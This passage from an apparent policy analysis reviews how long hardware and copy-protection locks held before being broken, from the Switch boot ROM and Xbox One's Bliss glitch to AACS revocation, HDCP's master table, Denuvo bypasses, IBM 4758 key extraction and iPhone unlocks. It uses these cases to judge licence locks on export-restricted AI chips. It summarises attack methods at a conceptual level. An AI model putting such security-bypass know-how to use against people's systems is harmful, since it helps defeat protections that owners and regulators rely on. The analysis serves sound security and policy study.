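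The boot ROM is permanent, so an ordinary update could not fix the flaw. Nvidia had provided for small corrections, but only the factory could write them into the chip. Temkin said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018) that the boot ROM "cannot be patched once a device has left the factory". Nintendo could correct the flaw in new consoles, but every Switch already made would stay vulnerable, according to a fail0verflow announcement quoted by Digital Trends. Phones have had boot ROM flaws with the same consequence.

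The hacking group fail0verflow estimated that about 30 million of the 73 million Wiis sold by late 2010 had left the factory before Nintendo corrected a flaw in their start-up code. Only about 1 million people had installed the group's program for running unofficial software, because most console owners had no use for it. A company with thousands of restricted AI chips would be more likely to unlock all of them.

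Any remaining enforcement had to come from outside the console. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that Nintendo might be able to detect altered consoles and bar them from online play, and that games had their own encryption. Barring altered consoles works only if the server can detect them, and the flaw exposed secrets stored in the chip's fuses that could help an altered console pass as intact. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, warns that products with an unpatchable root of trust may have to be taken out of service.

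Several groups were trying to hack the Switch at once. Fail0verflow released its own boot ROM attack at about the same time as Temkin, so Nintendo would probably have gained little time if either had kept their attack secret.

Nintendo's next console, the Switch 2, went on sale in June 2025. Mirchandani reported in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (October 2026) that it had been jailbroken with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, though the method had limitations and was not a one-click hack. Barr, in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (2026), describes amateurs with AI tools taking consoles apart. Neither writer measures how much time the tools saved. If they saved a lot, the time it took to break older consoles will overstate how long a similar lock would last now.

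### Xbox One: an attack should cost more than ten games

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. When Microsoft engineer Tony Chen publicly explained its design in 2019, nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating in almost six years. Chen (2019) said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier console to play copied games.

In Chen's threat model, the attacker is the console's owner, who can watch or change any signal outside the main processor, including everything that arrives from the disc drive, hard drive or memory. Chen trusts only the processor, because altering circuits with details 28 nanometres across would cost too much. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, complain that research on protecting circuit boards often cites console modification chips but rarely discusses a product's security architecture. Chen's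 approach avoids having to protect the board by not relying on it.

According to 3mdeb's notes, Microsoft also wanted any attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that an owner would do better to buy games than to break the lock to get them free. Microsoft did not design the lock to stop someone willing to spend thousands of dollars on laboratory tools. According to the notes, Chen told the audience about a group that had stripped chips layer by layer, planned where to drill, and defeated the protections. If the notes are accurate, specialists had already beaten the lock by 2019, with the kind of expensive attack it was not designed to stop. A maker applying the same rule to an AI chip would need a far higher figure, because unlocking one can be worth much more than ten games.

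A separate security processor inside the main processor checks each stage of the start-up and records its fingerprint. Each encryption key is available only during the stage that needs it. Fuses let Microsoft revoke old firmware. Updates replace whole read-only files, so restarting the console returns it to a known state. According to the abstract for security researcher Markus Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the keys also change between versions. An attacker who breaks one version therefore cannot decrypt or run the next. Microsoft could recover from a breach of any part of this system except the boot ROM, which it could not replace.

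The first widely available bypass affected only one of the replaceable parts. In July 2024, carrot_c4k3 and landaire published *Collateral Damage CVE-2024-30088 Privilege Escalation*, an attack that used a flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The attack started from an app named Game Script and worked on three versions of the system software, on both the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles.

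The attack gave the owner control of the virtual machine that runs apps, a simulated computer kept separate from the console's other software. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of the attack's developers said it was not a jailbreak. It did not allow piracy, and owners could already control the same environment by switching on the console's official developer mode. By 15 August Microsoft had fixed the flaw, removed the app from its store and blocked it, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

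In 2026, Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack that compromised the Xbox One's boot ROM. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) discussed it in March, a little over 12 years after the console's launch. The attack uses two precisely timed voltage drops. The first disables a memory safeguard, and the second diverts the security processor to code that the attacker supplies. Because this happens before the console checks any signature, the attacker can decrypt and change all the later firmware.

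Microsoft had prepared for such attacks with random delays and repeated checks. It had also disabled the connections that engineers normally use to observe a chip, so Gaasedelen had to build his own tools to see what the processor was doing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about 1 per cent for each of the two voltage drops, so both succeed in about one restart in 10,000. At an assumed one restart per second, that would take just under three hours on average. Finding the right settings took millions of restarts, but most of that work went into discovering the attack. It is unclear how much of it would have to be repeated for each further console, and whether the total cost would exceed Microsoft's $600.

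TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the attack as limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use. Microsoft had already improved the hardware. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists protection against glitching, another name for this kind of fault injection, among the features of the later Xbox One X. For now, Bliss is a per-chip attack that mainly helps researchers, but the firmware it decrypts could lead to a reusable break.

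### Why the Xbox One lasted twelve years

Microsoft's design is one explanation for this record. Another is that few people had much reason to attack the console. In developer mode, owners could install their own programs and emulators, which imitate older consoles. Hacker News readers discussing the 2026 attack added that most Xbox One games were also available on PCs, which pirates and cheaters could use instead. Slides from the University of Waterloo likewise suggest developer mode as a compromise that might delay attacks.

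This applies Steil's argument about the PlayStation 3 to a second console, and the 2024 attack gives it some support. Two capable researchers found a serious flaw, but it only gave them access that Microsoft already offered for free, so anyone who just wanted to run an emulator had no reason to go further.

But Microsoft did not open developer mode to ordinary owners until 2016. For more than two years, the Xbox One was as closed to hobbyists as the Xbox 360 had been, yet it went without a public break for more than twice Steil's 12 months. Developer mode also did not help pirates, who had been motivated enough to rewrite the Xbox 360 disc drive's firmware.

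The attacks are better evidence for the design. In 2024 control of the Xbox One's app environment did not give access to games, whereas on the PlayStation 3 control of the operating system had been enough for piracy. In 2026 an expert who wanted to break the Xbox One still needed new instruments and millions of attempts. The Switch, which had a flawed boot ROM and no official way for hobbyists to run their own software, lasted 13 months.

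The design therefore explains why attackers who tried got so little, and weaker motives probably reduced how many tried. Nobody knows how many did, so nobody can say how many of the 12 years were due to the design and how many to weaker motives. Microsoft now seems to be pursuing openness for its own sake. In October 2026 it set up a division called Xbox Labs, which Barr interprets as an embrace of console modification.

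The seller of a restricted AI chip could copy most of the Xbox One's design but would struggle to copy developer mode, which let Microsoft give hobbyists what they wanted and still protect its games. If a buyer wants to train a large model and the chip is locked to prevent that, the buyer has a reason to attack the lock from the first day.

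## Copy protection on discs, pay television and PC games

Microsoft designed the Xbox One so that the company could replace most parts of the lock after an attack. Film studios, television companies and games publishers have relied on replacement for longer. They keep releasing new products, so a break in last year's lock matters less if this year's films or games use a new one. Their experience shows how quickly defenders can replace a lock and how quickly attackers break the new one.

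The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted DVD films with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. Every disc and player used the same scheme, and the industry had no practical way to stop a compromised player from opening new discs. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that removed the protection. Changing the scheme would have made existing players useless, so studios kept selling DVDs with CSS after it was broken.

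People were still buying DVDs years after the copy protection was broken, and the Los Angeles Times (2007) put North American sales at more than $16 billion. Hollywood had fought to keep copying programs out of mainstream shops, and the newspaper suggested that even a broken lock can be enough to "keep honest people honest".

### Leaving one player off the next disc

In 2006 the industry introduced the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) for HD DVD and Blu-ray, two rival successors to the DVD. It used 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values to try one by one. According to slides from a Chaos Computer Club talk, AACS had four revocation mechanisms and well over a dozen kinds of key. The most important mechanism let the publisher prevent a compromised player from playing any future discs.

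A disc player may never go online, so the publisher can reach it only through the discs its owner buys. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, by Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, presents a method designed for such players, which cannot update themselves.

In a system with eight disc players, player 5 holds secrets from which it can calculate a key called "everyone except 1", another called "everyone except 2", and so on, but not "everyone except 5". Each of the other players can likewise calculate every key except the one that excludes it. If someone steals player 5's secrets, the publisher locks the next disc with "everyone except 5". The other seven players can still open that disc, but the stolen secrets cannot unlock it.

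No player could store a separate key for each of the billions of others, so the method places the players at the tips of a branching tree, and each player calculates the keys it needs from a few hundred stored ones. The tree also lets the publisher exclude a whole branch at once, such as every copy of one program. Financial Cryptography (2007) describes the AACS tree as having 31 levels, which gives about 2.1 billion (2³¹) places for players.

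Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) explained how a player opens a disc. The player uses its stored device keys to calculate a processing key, which is the "everyone except" key in the example above. The processing key decrypts the title key, which decrypts the film. A thief who has a player's device keys can open every disc that the player can, not just the one film that a title key opens.

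One processing key opened every early disc, though it should have been little more useful than a title key. The first discs had no compromised players to exclude, and according to Financial Cryptography, the publisher had marked one unused place in the tree as revoked from the start. Every early disc was therefore locked in the same way, excluding that unused place but no actual player.

### Discs broken before they went on sale

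| Date | Attackers | AACS and the studios |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2006 | | First discs go on sale |
| 26 December 2006 | A programmer called muslix64 releases a tool that copies a film once the user has its title key | |
| 11 February 2007 | Arnezami, a member of an internet forum, publishes the processing key for every disc on sale | |
| 24 February 2007 | Another forum member finds the device key of WinDVD, a player program for PCs | |
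| 16 April 2007 | | AACS announces that it has revoked the keys of certain PC players |
| 17 May 2007 | SlySoft, a company in Antigua, releases software that opens the new discs | |
| 22 May 2007 | | First discs that exclude the old keys go on sale |
| 23 May 2007 | An anonymous blog reader posts the new processing key | |
| 30 October 2007 | Attackers break the next version | |

AACS lasted eight months before the first partial bypass and almost ten before someone published a key that unlocked every disc released by then. Discs that excluded that key reached shops 100 days later, but SlySoft had cracked the new protection five days before their release. TV Technology's *Latest AACS copy protection for HD home video already cracked* mentions a demonstration on a set of the *Matrix* films that had shipped early.

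AACS responded slowly partly because its contracts entitled player makers to 90 days' notice before it revoked their keys, according to *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, a post on the Princeton researchers' blog, Freedom to Tinker. SlySoft had secretly extracted a key from a different player and used it only after AACS had revoked all the others. Revoking this key too would take another 90 days, and every disc sold in the meantime would remain decryptable.

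The makers of PC players also had to rewrite their programs. If they had changed only the keys, attackers could have found the new ones with the same search, as Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out. PC players were the easiest target because the keys had to pass through memory that the computer's owner could read. For the next format, Ultra HD Blu-ray, PC players relied on a trusted execution environment in Intel's processors.

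AACS's lawyers also demanded that websites remove the first processing key. Boing Boing (2007) counted more than a million republications of it in response.

Before AACS could revoke a key, it had to identify the player the key came from. An attacker might keep the device keys secret and run a website that used them to unlock other people's discs. AACS could trace such a site's keys by submitting a fake disc header (the data from which a player works out the title key) that only half of all players could open. The result would rule out half the suspects, so about 31 rounds would narrow 2.1 billion places to one. This would not work if someone published a processing key, because many players can calculate the same one. Financial Cryptography warned that AACS would seemingly have no answer to a processing key taken from a standalone player and shared by most such players.

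Revocation could also expose more discs. Freedom to Tinker describes an attacker who has a player's device keys but publishes only a few title keys each week, so that AACS will not revoke the player. Once AACS revokes it, the attacker has no reason to keep the device keys secret, and publishing them lets others decrypt every disc already sold. AACS might therefore do better to tolerate a small leak, and an attacker who understood this could keep the leak small enough to be tolerated.

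Of the later versions, one released in April 2008 lasted five days, and another, released in August 2008, was broken on the day it came out. Two from that autumn lasted about six months, measured to the date hobbyists announced they had broken them, but commercial copying programs may have broken them sooner.

### A formula for the race

In January 2007, before most of these events, Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) had reduced the contest to two numbers. C is the average time attackers need to compromise a new player. L measures how quickly a disc loses its commercial value, on the assumption that the value falls exponentially after release. If both sides play as well as they can, the share of the protection's value that the studios keep is about

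C / (C + L)

If C is 3 weeks and L is 12 weeks, the studios keep 3/15, or 20 per cent. If the figures are swapped, they keep 80 per cent. The post's guess was that C would be weeks and L months, which was bad for AACS because the studios' share would be low.

The formula was probably too favorable to the studios, because it assumes that the defender can exclude a compromised player as soon as the attacker uses it, and AACS needed at least 90 days. One reader thought the formula instead undervalued copy protection, because it left out the nuisance of copying, which puts off many people even when the lock is broken. The reader's example was DVDs, for which C was already zero. CSS was therefore worthless by the formula, yet the studios evidently still valued it.

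### A master key that nobody could revoke

Revocation withdraws trust from one device at a time, so it fails if attackers learn the secret used to make every device's keys. This happened to High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), Intel's system for encrypting video on the cable between a player and a screen.

HDCP starts from a secret table M with 40 rows and 40 columns, symmetric about its diagonal. Each device has a public identity v, a list of 40 ones and zeros, and a private list of 40 numbers, calculated as Mv. When player A meets screen B they exchange identities, and each adds up its private numbers in the positions where the other's identity has a one. Because the table is symmetric, both arrive at the same total:

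v_B · (M v_A) = v_A · (M v_B)

The two devices use this total as a shared key. For example, in a table with two rows, (3, 5) and (5, 2), device A has the identity (1, 0) and the private numbers 3 and 5, while device B has the identity (0, 1) and the private numbers 5 and 2. B's identity tells A to pick its second number, and A's identity tells B to pick its first, so both get 5.

Anyone who has the table can do the same calculation for any identity. In 2001 cryptographers warned that the private numbers of about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct the table, since each device supplies 40 equations and the table has 1,600 entries. In September 2010 someone posted the table online, and Intel confirmed that it worked. Discs could carry a list of revoked identities, but a pirate could now invent a new identity or copy an ordinary television's. The only fix was a new system, which existing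 screens could not use. A chip maker that calculated every chip's identity key from one master secret would run the same risk.

### New cards for pay television

Pay-television companies made the secret easier to replace by putting it in a removable smart card, which was cheap enough to post to every subscriber. *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, a 1996 paper by Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn, describes an attack on cards that arrived with all channels switched on. The broadcaster then sent signals to switch off the channels a customer had not paid for. To record such a change, the card needed a particular voltage, which it received through a separate metal contact. Customers covered the contact with tape, cancelled their subscriptions and went on watching.

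This resembles the case of the chip owner who never installs an update, except that a broadcaster could eventually send out new cards and stop supporting the old ones. The American satellite company DirecTV also attacked altered cards remotely. For months it sent its cards small fragments of code along with the normal signal. Receivers checked for the fragments, so pirates had to accept them on altered cards too. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, a final fragment completed a program that found altered cards and wrote a permanent fault into them. Reports from the time put the number disabled at around 100,000. Pirates later revived some of the cards, and DirecTV eventually replaced the whole generation.

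DirecTV could do this because even pirates needed its signal every day. Disc publishers had less leverage, because owners of compromised players wanted new films but could keep watching old ones. An AI chip that is already running needs nothing more from its maker, unless the maker built it to require new licences.

### What six weeks of delay is worth to a game

The publisher of a PC game needs its lock to last only for the first few weeks after release, when most sales happen. Many publishers use Denuvo, a program made by an Austrian firm of the same name owned by the security company Irdeto. The program scrambles parts of a game's code and checks that the game is running on a computer with a valid licence.

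William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated what that protection is worth. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, his sample was 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers broke the protection on some games early, on others late and on some never. Volckmann compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games that were still protected at the same age. In a passage that TweakTown reprints, he says he exploits "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked".

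Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a game loses about 20 per cent of its revenue if a crack appears in the first week, and about 5 per cent if it appears after six weeks. After 12 weeks, a crack makes almost no difference. Accounts of the average loss differ. Slashdot gives 19 per cent, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent over the first 12 weeks.

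A lock that holds for six weeks therefore saves about three-quarters of the revenue that a first-week crack would cost. For a game that would have earned $100 million, it saves about $15 million. If the loss shrinks exponentially, L in the Princeton formula would be about four weeks.

Volckmann had no sales figures, so he estimated sales from the number of user reviews and players on Steam. His method also depends on crack timing being unrelated to how well a game would have sold. That may not hold, because crackers choose their targets and may prefer popular games. Since every game in the sample had Denuvo, the study could not measure how many customers avoided a game because of it. According to heise online, Volckmann suggested that publishers could remove Denuvo after 12 weeks and perhaps win back some of those customers.

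### From a year and a half to one hour

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* traces how long Denuvo delayed pirates after each round of changes:

| Period | Time from a game's release to a public crack or bypass |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| 2016 version | About a year and a half without a break |
| 2017 | Often the day of release |
| 2018 | Weeks or months |
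| 2020 to 2025 | Well after release; most games stayed uncracked |
| Early 2026 | Hours for several major games |

The time needed to crack Denuvo rises and falls as each side improves, so no single number describes its strength. The long quiet period after 2020 was partly due to a shortage of attackers. Apparently only two people were trying to crack it in those years, first one known as Empress and then another known as voices38.

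Before December 2025, a cracker had to find and remove Denuvo's checks separately in each game, which could take months. That month, a group called MKDev demonstrated a method that leaves the game almost unchanged. A hypervisor running beneath Windows intercepts Denuvo's queries about the computer and returns the values needed to pass the checks. Most of the work carries over from one game to the next, which makes the method close to a reusable break. Denuvo's protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* lasted about an hour in 2026. Later that year, Maruccia reported in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that every known Denuvo game had a crack or a bypass, apart from some virtual-reality titles.

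The bypass weakens users' security because they have to switch off several Windows defences and give a pirate group's program complete control of the computer. A forum administrator quoted in TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* warned that a flaw in that program could give an intruder undetectable access. A company using such a method would face less risk if it could isolate the computers from the internet.

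Irdeto promised updated protection that would not slow games down. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* also mentions an unconfirmed report that some games would have to contact a server every 14 days. This requirement would make buyers depend on the publisher, much as subscribers depended on DirecTV.

Irdeto also went to court. In September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Ten days after that report, Sobiraj wrote in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026) that DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the bypasses, had announced it was stopping after Irdeto asked a court to help identify voices38. Such legal pressure works on people who publish their breaks, but a company that quietly unlocked its own chips would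 be harder to find and, if it were abroad, harder to sue.

### One copied film and one unlocked chip

In 2002 four Microsoft researchers gave a general reason to expect copy protection to fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content without permission, from file-sharing networks to copying discs for friends. Freedom to Tinker (2002) summarises their argument in three steps:

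1. Nobody can stop people sharing files if they want to.
2. Copy protection must therefore be perfect, because a single unprotected copy can supply everyone.
3. No copy protection is likely to be good enough to prevent that single copy.

The blog called the second step "break once, infringe anywhere".

AACS supports the third step, since attackers kept finding another player to break. The second step is too strong. DVDs sold well even though everyone knew their lock was broken, and Volckmann's figures suggest that a game loses almost no revenue if no unprotected copy appears for the first three months. An imperfect lock can still be worth having if the product loses its value before attackers break the lock, or if copying remains difficult enough to deter people.

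The argument applies even less well to chips. Once someone has copied a film, each further copy costs almost nothing, and the people who receive it do not need to break the copy protection. A program that unlocks a chip can spread in the same way, but every user still has to buy the hardware, get it past export controls, and power and cool it. Unlocking 24 of a smuggler's 2,400 restricted chips releases 1 per cent of their computing power, whereas copying one of 2,400 discs would release the film to everybody.

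A reusable break removes much of this protection for chips that have already left the country, because their owner has already bought and installed them and needs only the program. The number of chips abroad then limits the damage, and sellers can keep that number from growing by stopping further shipments. A film studio has no similar way to limit copies of a film that is already online. But a model that a company trains on unlocked chips is a file, and it can spread as freely as a film if the company releases it or someone steals it.

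## Bank security modules and iPhones

Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in a hardware security module, a small computer in a sealed case that uses the keys without releasing them. This is meant to prevent a problem similar to that of disc players, which repeatedly exposed their keys because the keys had to pass through machines that their owners could read. Hardware security modules and the iPhone are the usual examples of locks that work. Both have resisted some attacks for many years and failed quickly against others.

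### A case that erases its keys

Early modules cut the power to the key memory when someone opened the lid. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how attackers then cut through the casing, so makers added light and tilt sensors. A maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next, so makers set the circuits in epoxy, which patient attackers scraped away with a knife.

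IBM's 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had a better barrier. IBM wrapped the circuits in a urethane sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conducting tracks, then embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material. Anyone cutting in would struggle to find the tracks and would probably break one.

When a track broke, the module erased the keys, which it kept in battery-backed memory. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) explain in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* that hardware did this on its own because software would have been too slow. The module could not be sure of erasing its flash memory in time, so it encrypted the larger files stored there with a key from the battery-backed memory.

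Extreme temperatures, abnormal voltages and radiation also triggered erasure. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* explains that the temperature sensor is there because very cold memory keeps its contents after losing power, perhaps long enough for an attacker to cut through the barrier.

Each module also generated its own secret, so opening one would not expose the others' secrets. HDCP lacked this protection because it relied on a single master table.

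Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 earned the first certificate issued at Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, then the highest grade in the US government's standard. Anderson and his students tried to attack it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. That is good evidence of the hardware's strength, but it comes from one university team, and few attackers can spend time with the modules because banks keep them in guarded rooms.

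Cheaper security chips fared worse against attackers with more to gain. Anderson describes pay-television pirates who hired commercial laboratories to reconstruct the chips in subscriber cards. An ion-beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits inside a chip, can now be rented for about $100 an hour. Reverse-engineering firms in China charge about 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a typical smart card with 100,000 gates. After that, copying another card of the same type costs only as much as reading out its memory. In 2018 the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov also got through a barrier of wire in epoxy, an ancestor of the 4758's sheet, and exposed the working, battery-powered chip behind it.

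The 4758's barrier also had drawbacks. An aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, cold enough to make a module erase itself in transit, and Anderson's group bought some on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. The sealed case trapped heat, which limited the speed of the parts inside. In 1999 the main processor ran at 66 MHz (Smith and Weingart, 1999). An AI chip gives off far more heat, so sealing it the same way would be harder.

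### The keys came out through permitted commands

In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, extracted keys from a 4758 without opening it. They attacked the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), IBM's software for cash-machine networks, which ran inside the module and accepted commands from the bank's computer. They were after the key that a bank uses to calculate a customer's PIN from the account number. A thief with that key could make fake cards and withdraw cash from other people's accounts.

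The keys were for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from the 1970s. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, used a $995 circuit board that could test 33.3 million keys a second. At that speed, finding one particular key takes about 35 years on average.

They shortened the search by looking for thousands of keys at once. Banks split their most important keys into three parts and give each part to a different officer, who enters it separately. No officer can learn the key alone, but any one of them can change it by entering a different part. A dishonest officer could therefore create 16,384 (2¹⁴) keys that all differed from one unknown key by known amounts. Finding any of them would reveal the rest. The average time to the first success falls to

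2⁵⁶ / (2¹⁴ × 33.3 million) ≈ 132,000 seconds, or about 37 hours

The most valuable keys were triple DES keys, each made of two DES keys and far too strong to find by search. But the module let a user swap halves between keys. The researchers could find weak keys whose two halves were identical, combine halves from two of them into a strong key that they knew, and have the module export its secrets encrypted under that key.

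An earlier theoretical version of the attack needed three separate visits to the module, with a week to a month of computing between visits. Bank auditors would probably have noticed. Clayton and Bond changed the attack so that the attacker could collect all the necessary data in one 10-minute session and do the searching elsewhere. The University of Cambridge summary, written in 2001, gives the session length as about 20 minutes. The attacker had to be an insider with permission to combine key parts, but could act alone. Two trials in a simulated bank, in late summer and October 2001, needed about 27 and 31 hours of searching.

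IBM warned users in early November 2001 and released corrected software on 5 February 2002, a little over five months after the first successful trial. The update included settings that let banks turn the corrections off and still use its other features. While studying the attack, IBM found that its programmers had failed to block an export that the specification prohibited, so part of the researchers' work had been unnecessary.

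The Level 4 certificate was still correct because it covered the module and its resistance to tampering, while the keys had leaked through an application running on the module. According to Anderson, critics of the FIPS standard complained that it did not cover attacks through a module's commands.

Similar attacks on other modules followed. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a programming error in a Gemalto module. They did most of the work on an emulator, a software imitation of the module that the maker supplied to developers, and then confirmed the error on a real module. The result was a reusable break that let them load their own firmware and copy out every secret.

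Anderson attributes the weaknesses in the CCA largely to old commands that IBM kept so that the 4758 would work with earlier equipment. Card networks also continued to require new commands, some of which introduced new weaknesses. A licence lock on an AI chip could accept far fewer commands than a bank's PIN system, which would make the lock's software easier to check. The rest of the chip would still have to accept whatever programs the owner wanted to run.

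### Certified card terminals and a paperclip

Shops in Britain use smaller sealed devices to read bank cards and accept PINs. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) studied two of the most common models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 each.

Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation. To pass, a terminal had to meet at least one of four conditions:

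- Defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal.
- The terminal would detect a device inserted to steal PINs.
- Inserting such a device would take more than ten hours.
- Inserting it would cost more than $25,000.

The researchers found that neither terminal met any of them. They tapped the connection between the customer's card and the terminal with a bent paperclip on one model and a needle on the other. The connection carried the PIN and card details unencrypted, and these were enough to make a fake magnetic-strip card. The equipment to record and analyse the data cost a couple of hundred pounds. For the BBC programme *Newsnight*, they repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop without setting off its alarm.

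The sensors mostly worked as intended. They protected the bank's keys fairly well, but the customer's data travelled outside the protected area, along a circuit board. Harrison and colleagues note that the features an attacker has to reach on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those inside a chip. Encrypting the connection would have made the tap useless.

The report blames incentives as well as engineering. Shops bought terminals from a bank-approved list, while customers often bore the cost of fraud because banks accused them of carelessness. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* adds that the UK payments association APACS had approved the Ingenico terminal based on a secret report from an undisclosed laboratory. After the researchers reported their findings, APACS refused to withdraw the certificate, and the terminals stayed in service. A government that relied on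 certified AI chips would want to know which attacks the laboratory had tried, who had paid it, and what would happen to the certificate if someone broke the chip's security.

### Four locks on one phone

An iPhone has several locks, and each has a separate history.

| Lock | Introduced | Break | Could Apple repair phones already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier lock | June 2007 | August 2007, full, on single phones | Yes |
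| Restrictions on apps | June 2007 | Repeatedly, full, with public tools | Yes, for each flaw |
| Boot ROM, iPhone 4S to iPhone X | 2011 to 2017 | September 2019, full until the phone restarts | No |
| Secure Enclave | September 2013 | By March 2018, partial (passcode guessing) | Partly |

A carrier lock tied the first iPhone to the American network AT&T. The phone went on sale on 29 June 2007, and eight weeks later 17-year-old George Hotz (who went on to attack the PlayStation 3 as Geohot) showed one working on a rival network. He had spent about 500 hours on the work and used a soldering iron, according to the Associated Press's *Hacker picks iPhone's lock* (2007). In the version in the Honolulu Advertiser, Hotz put a reporter's SIM card into the phone, which then made calls on T-Mobile's network. The 11 days that Michael Steil's table gives for the iPhone must therefore refer to an earlier,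 smaller break.

Hotz warned of "a high probability of a bricked phone", meaning a dead one, in a blog post quoted in Scientific American's *iPhone Hacks Annoy AT&T but Are Unlikely to Bruise Apple*. But within weeks, an attack that had to be carried out on each chip had become reusable. Others found that the method did not need soldering, and on 24 August a group announced an unlock that used only software, according to Gizmodo's *the complete iphone unlock star wars timeline*.

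The second lock stops owners from installing software that Apple has not approved, and removing it is called jailbreaking. In October 2009 Hotz released a jailbreaking tool within days of the system version it worked on. Later versions took longer to jailbreak. Apple released iOS 6 in September 2012, and a public jailbreak, evasi0n, followed about four and a half months later, on 4 February 2013. Owners downloaded it more than seven million times in four days. Six weeks after its release, Apple fixed four of the six flaws it used. The next major version, iOS 7, lasted about three months before it was jailbroken.

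The third lock is the boot ROM. On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, which exploited a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the 8 and X. Apple could not repair these phones, for the same reason that Nintendo could not repair the Switch. The lock had lasted nearly eight years from the launch of the iPhone 4S, but less than two from that of the iPhone X. Fixing one copy of a flaw can lead attackers to another that the maker cannot fix. According to axi0mX, the clue to this flaw was Apple's 2018 fix to similar code in start-up software that it could update.

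The attack required a cable, its effect disappeared when the phone restarted, and it did not reveal the owner's passcode. On iPhones made since late 2013, a separate processor called the Secure Enclave protects the passcode. It combines the passcode with a secret fused into the chip to calculate the keys that decrypt the phone's data, so an attacker has to make each guess on the phone itself.

Apple designed each guess to take about 80 milliseconds. At that rate, trying all million six-digit passcodes would take about 22 hours, so the enclave also imposes longer waits after successive wrong guesses. By March 2018 American police forces could buy a device called GrayKey that got around enough of this protection to find passcodes on phones with an enclave. Apple responded that July with an update that blocks data connections through the phone's port once the phone has been locked for an hour.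 In 2020 the Chinese group Pangu announced a flaw in the enclave's boot ROM on some older chips that no update could fix. Apple's newer phones use a separate storage chip to help count wrong guesses.

The enclave therefore held up better than the other locks, though not perfectly. Even if its waiting periods failed completely, a long passcode would still be safe. At 80 milliseconds a guess, trying every six-character combination of lower-case letters and digits would take more than five years. A licence lock does not gain this protection, which depends partly on a secret that the rightful user knows and the attacker does not.

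### What an iPhone attack costs

Security companies and Apple publish what they will pay for attack methods. In 2015 Zerodium, a broker that resold them to governments, offered $1 million for one that could take over an iPhone through a web page. In 2019 it offered $2 million for one that needed no action by the user. Another broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for comparable attacks in 2024. Apple's highest standard reward rose from $200,000 in 2016 to $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in October 2025, with bonuses that can take the total above $5 million.

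The rise in prices suggests that attacks have become harder to find, but prices also depend on demand. Governments may pay more because more of their targets carry iPhones, even if attacks cost no more to develop. Brokers also pay for secrecy, and an advertised maximum doesn't show that anyone was paid that much. In 2020 Zerodium temporarily stopped buying several kinds of iPhone attack because researchers were offering it so many.

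The highest prices are also for remote attacks on someone else's phone, whereas the owner of a restricted chip has the hardware and can work on it for months. In 2025, Apple offered up to $500,000 for an attack on a locked phone in the attacker's hands, a quarter of its top standard award. A reusable attack at that price would cost about $210 for each of the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case. An AI chip might be easier or harder to attack than a phone, and there is no public market price for an attack on one.

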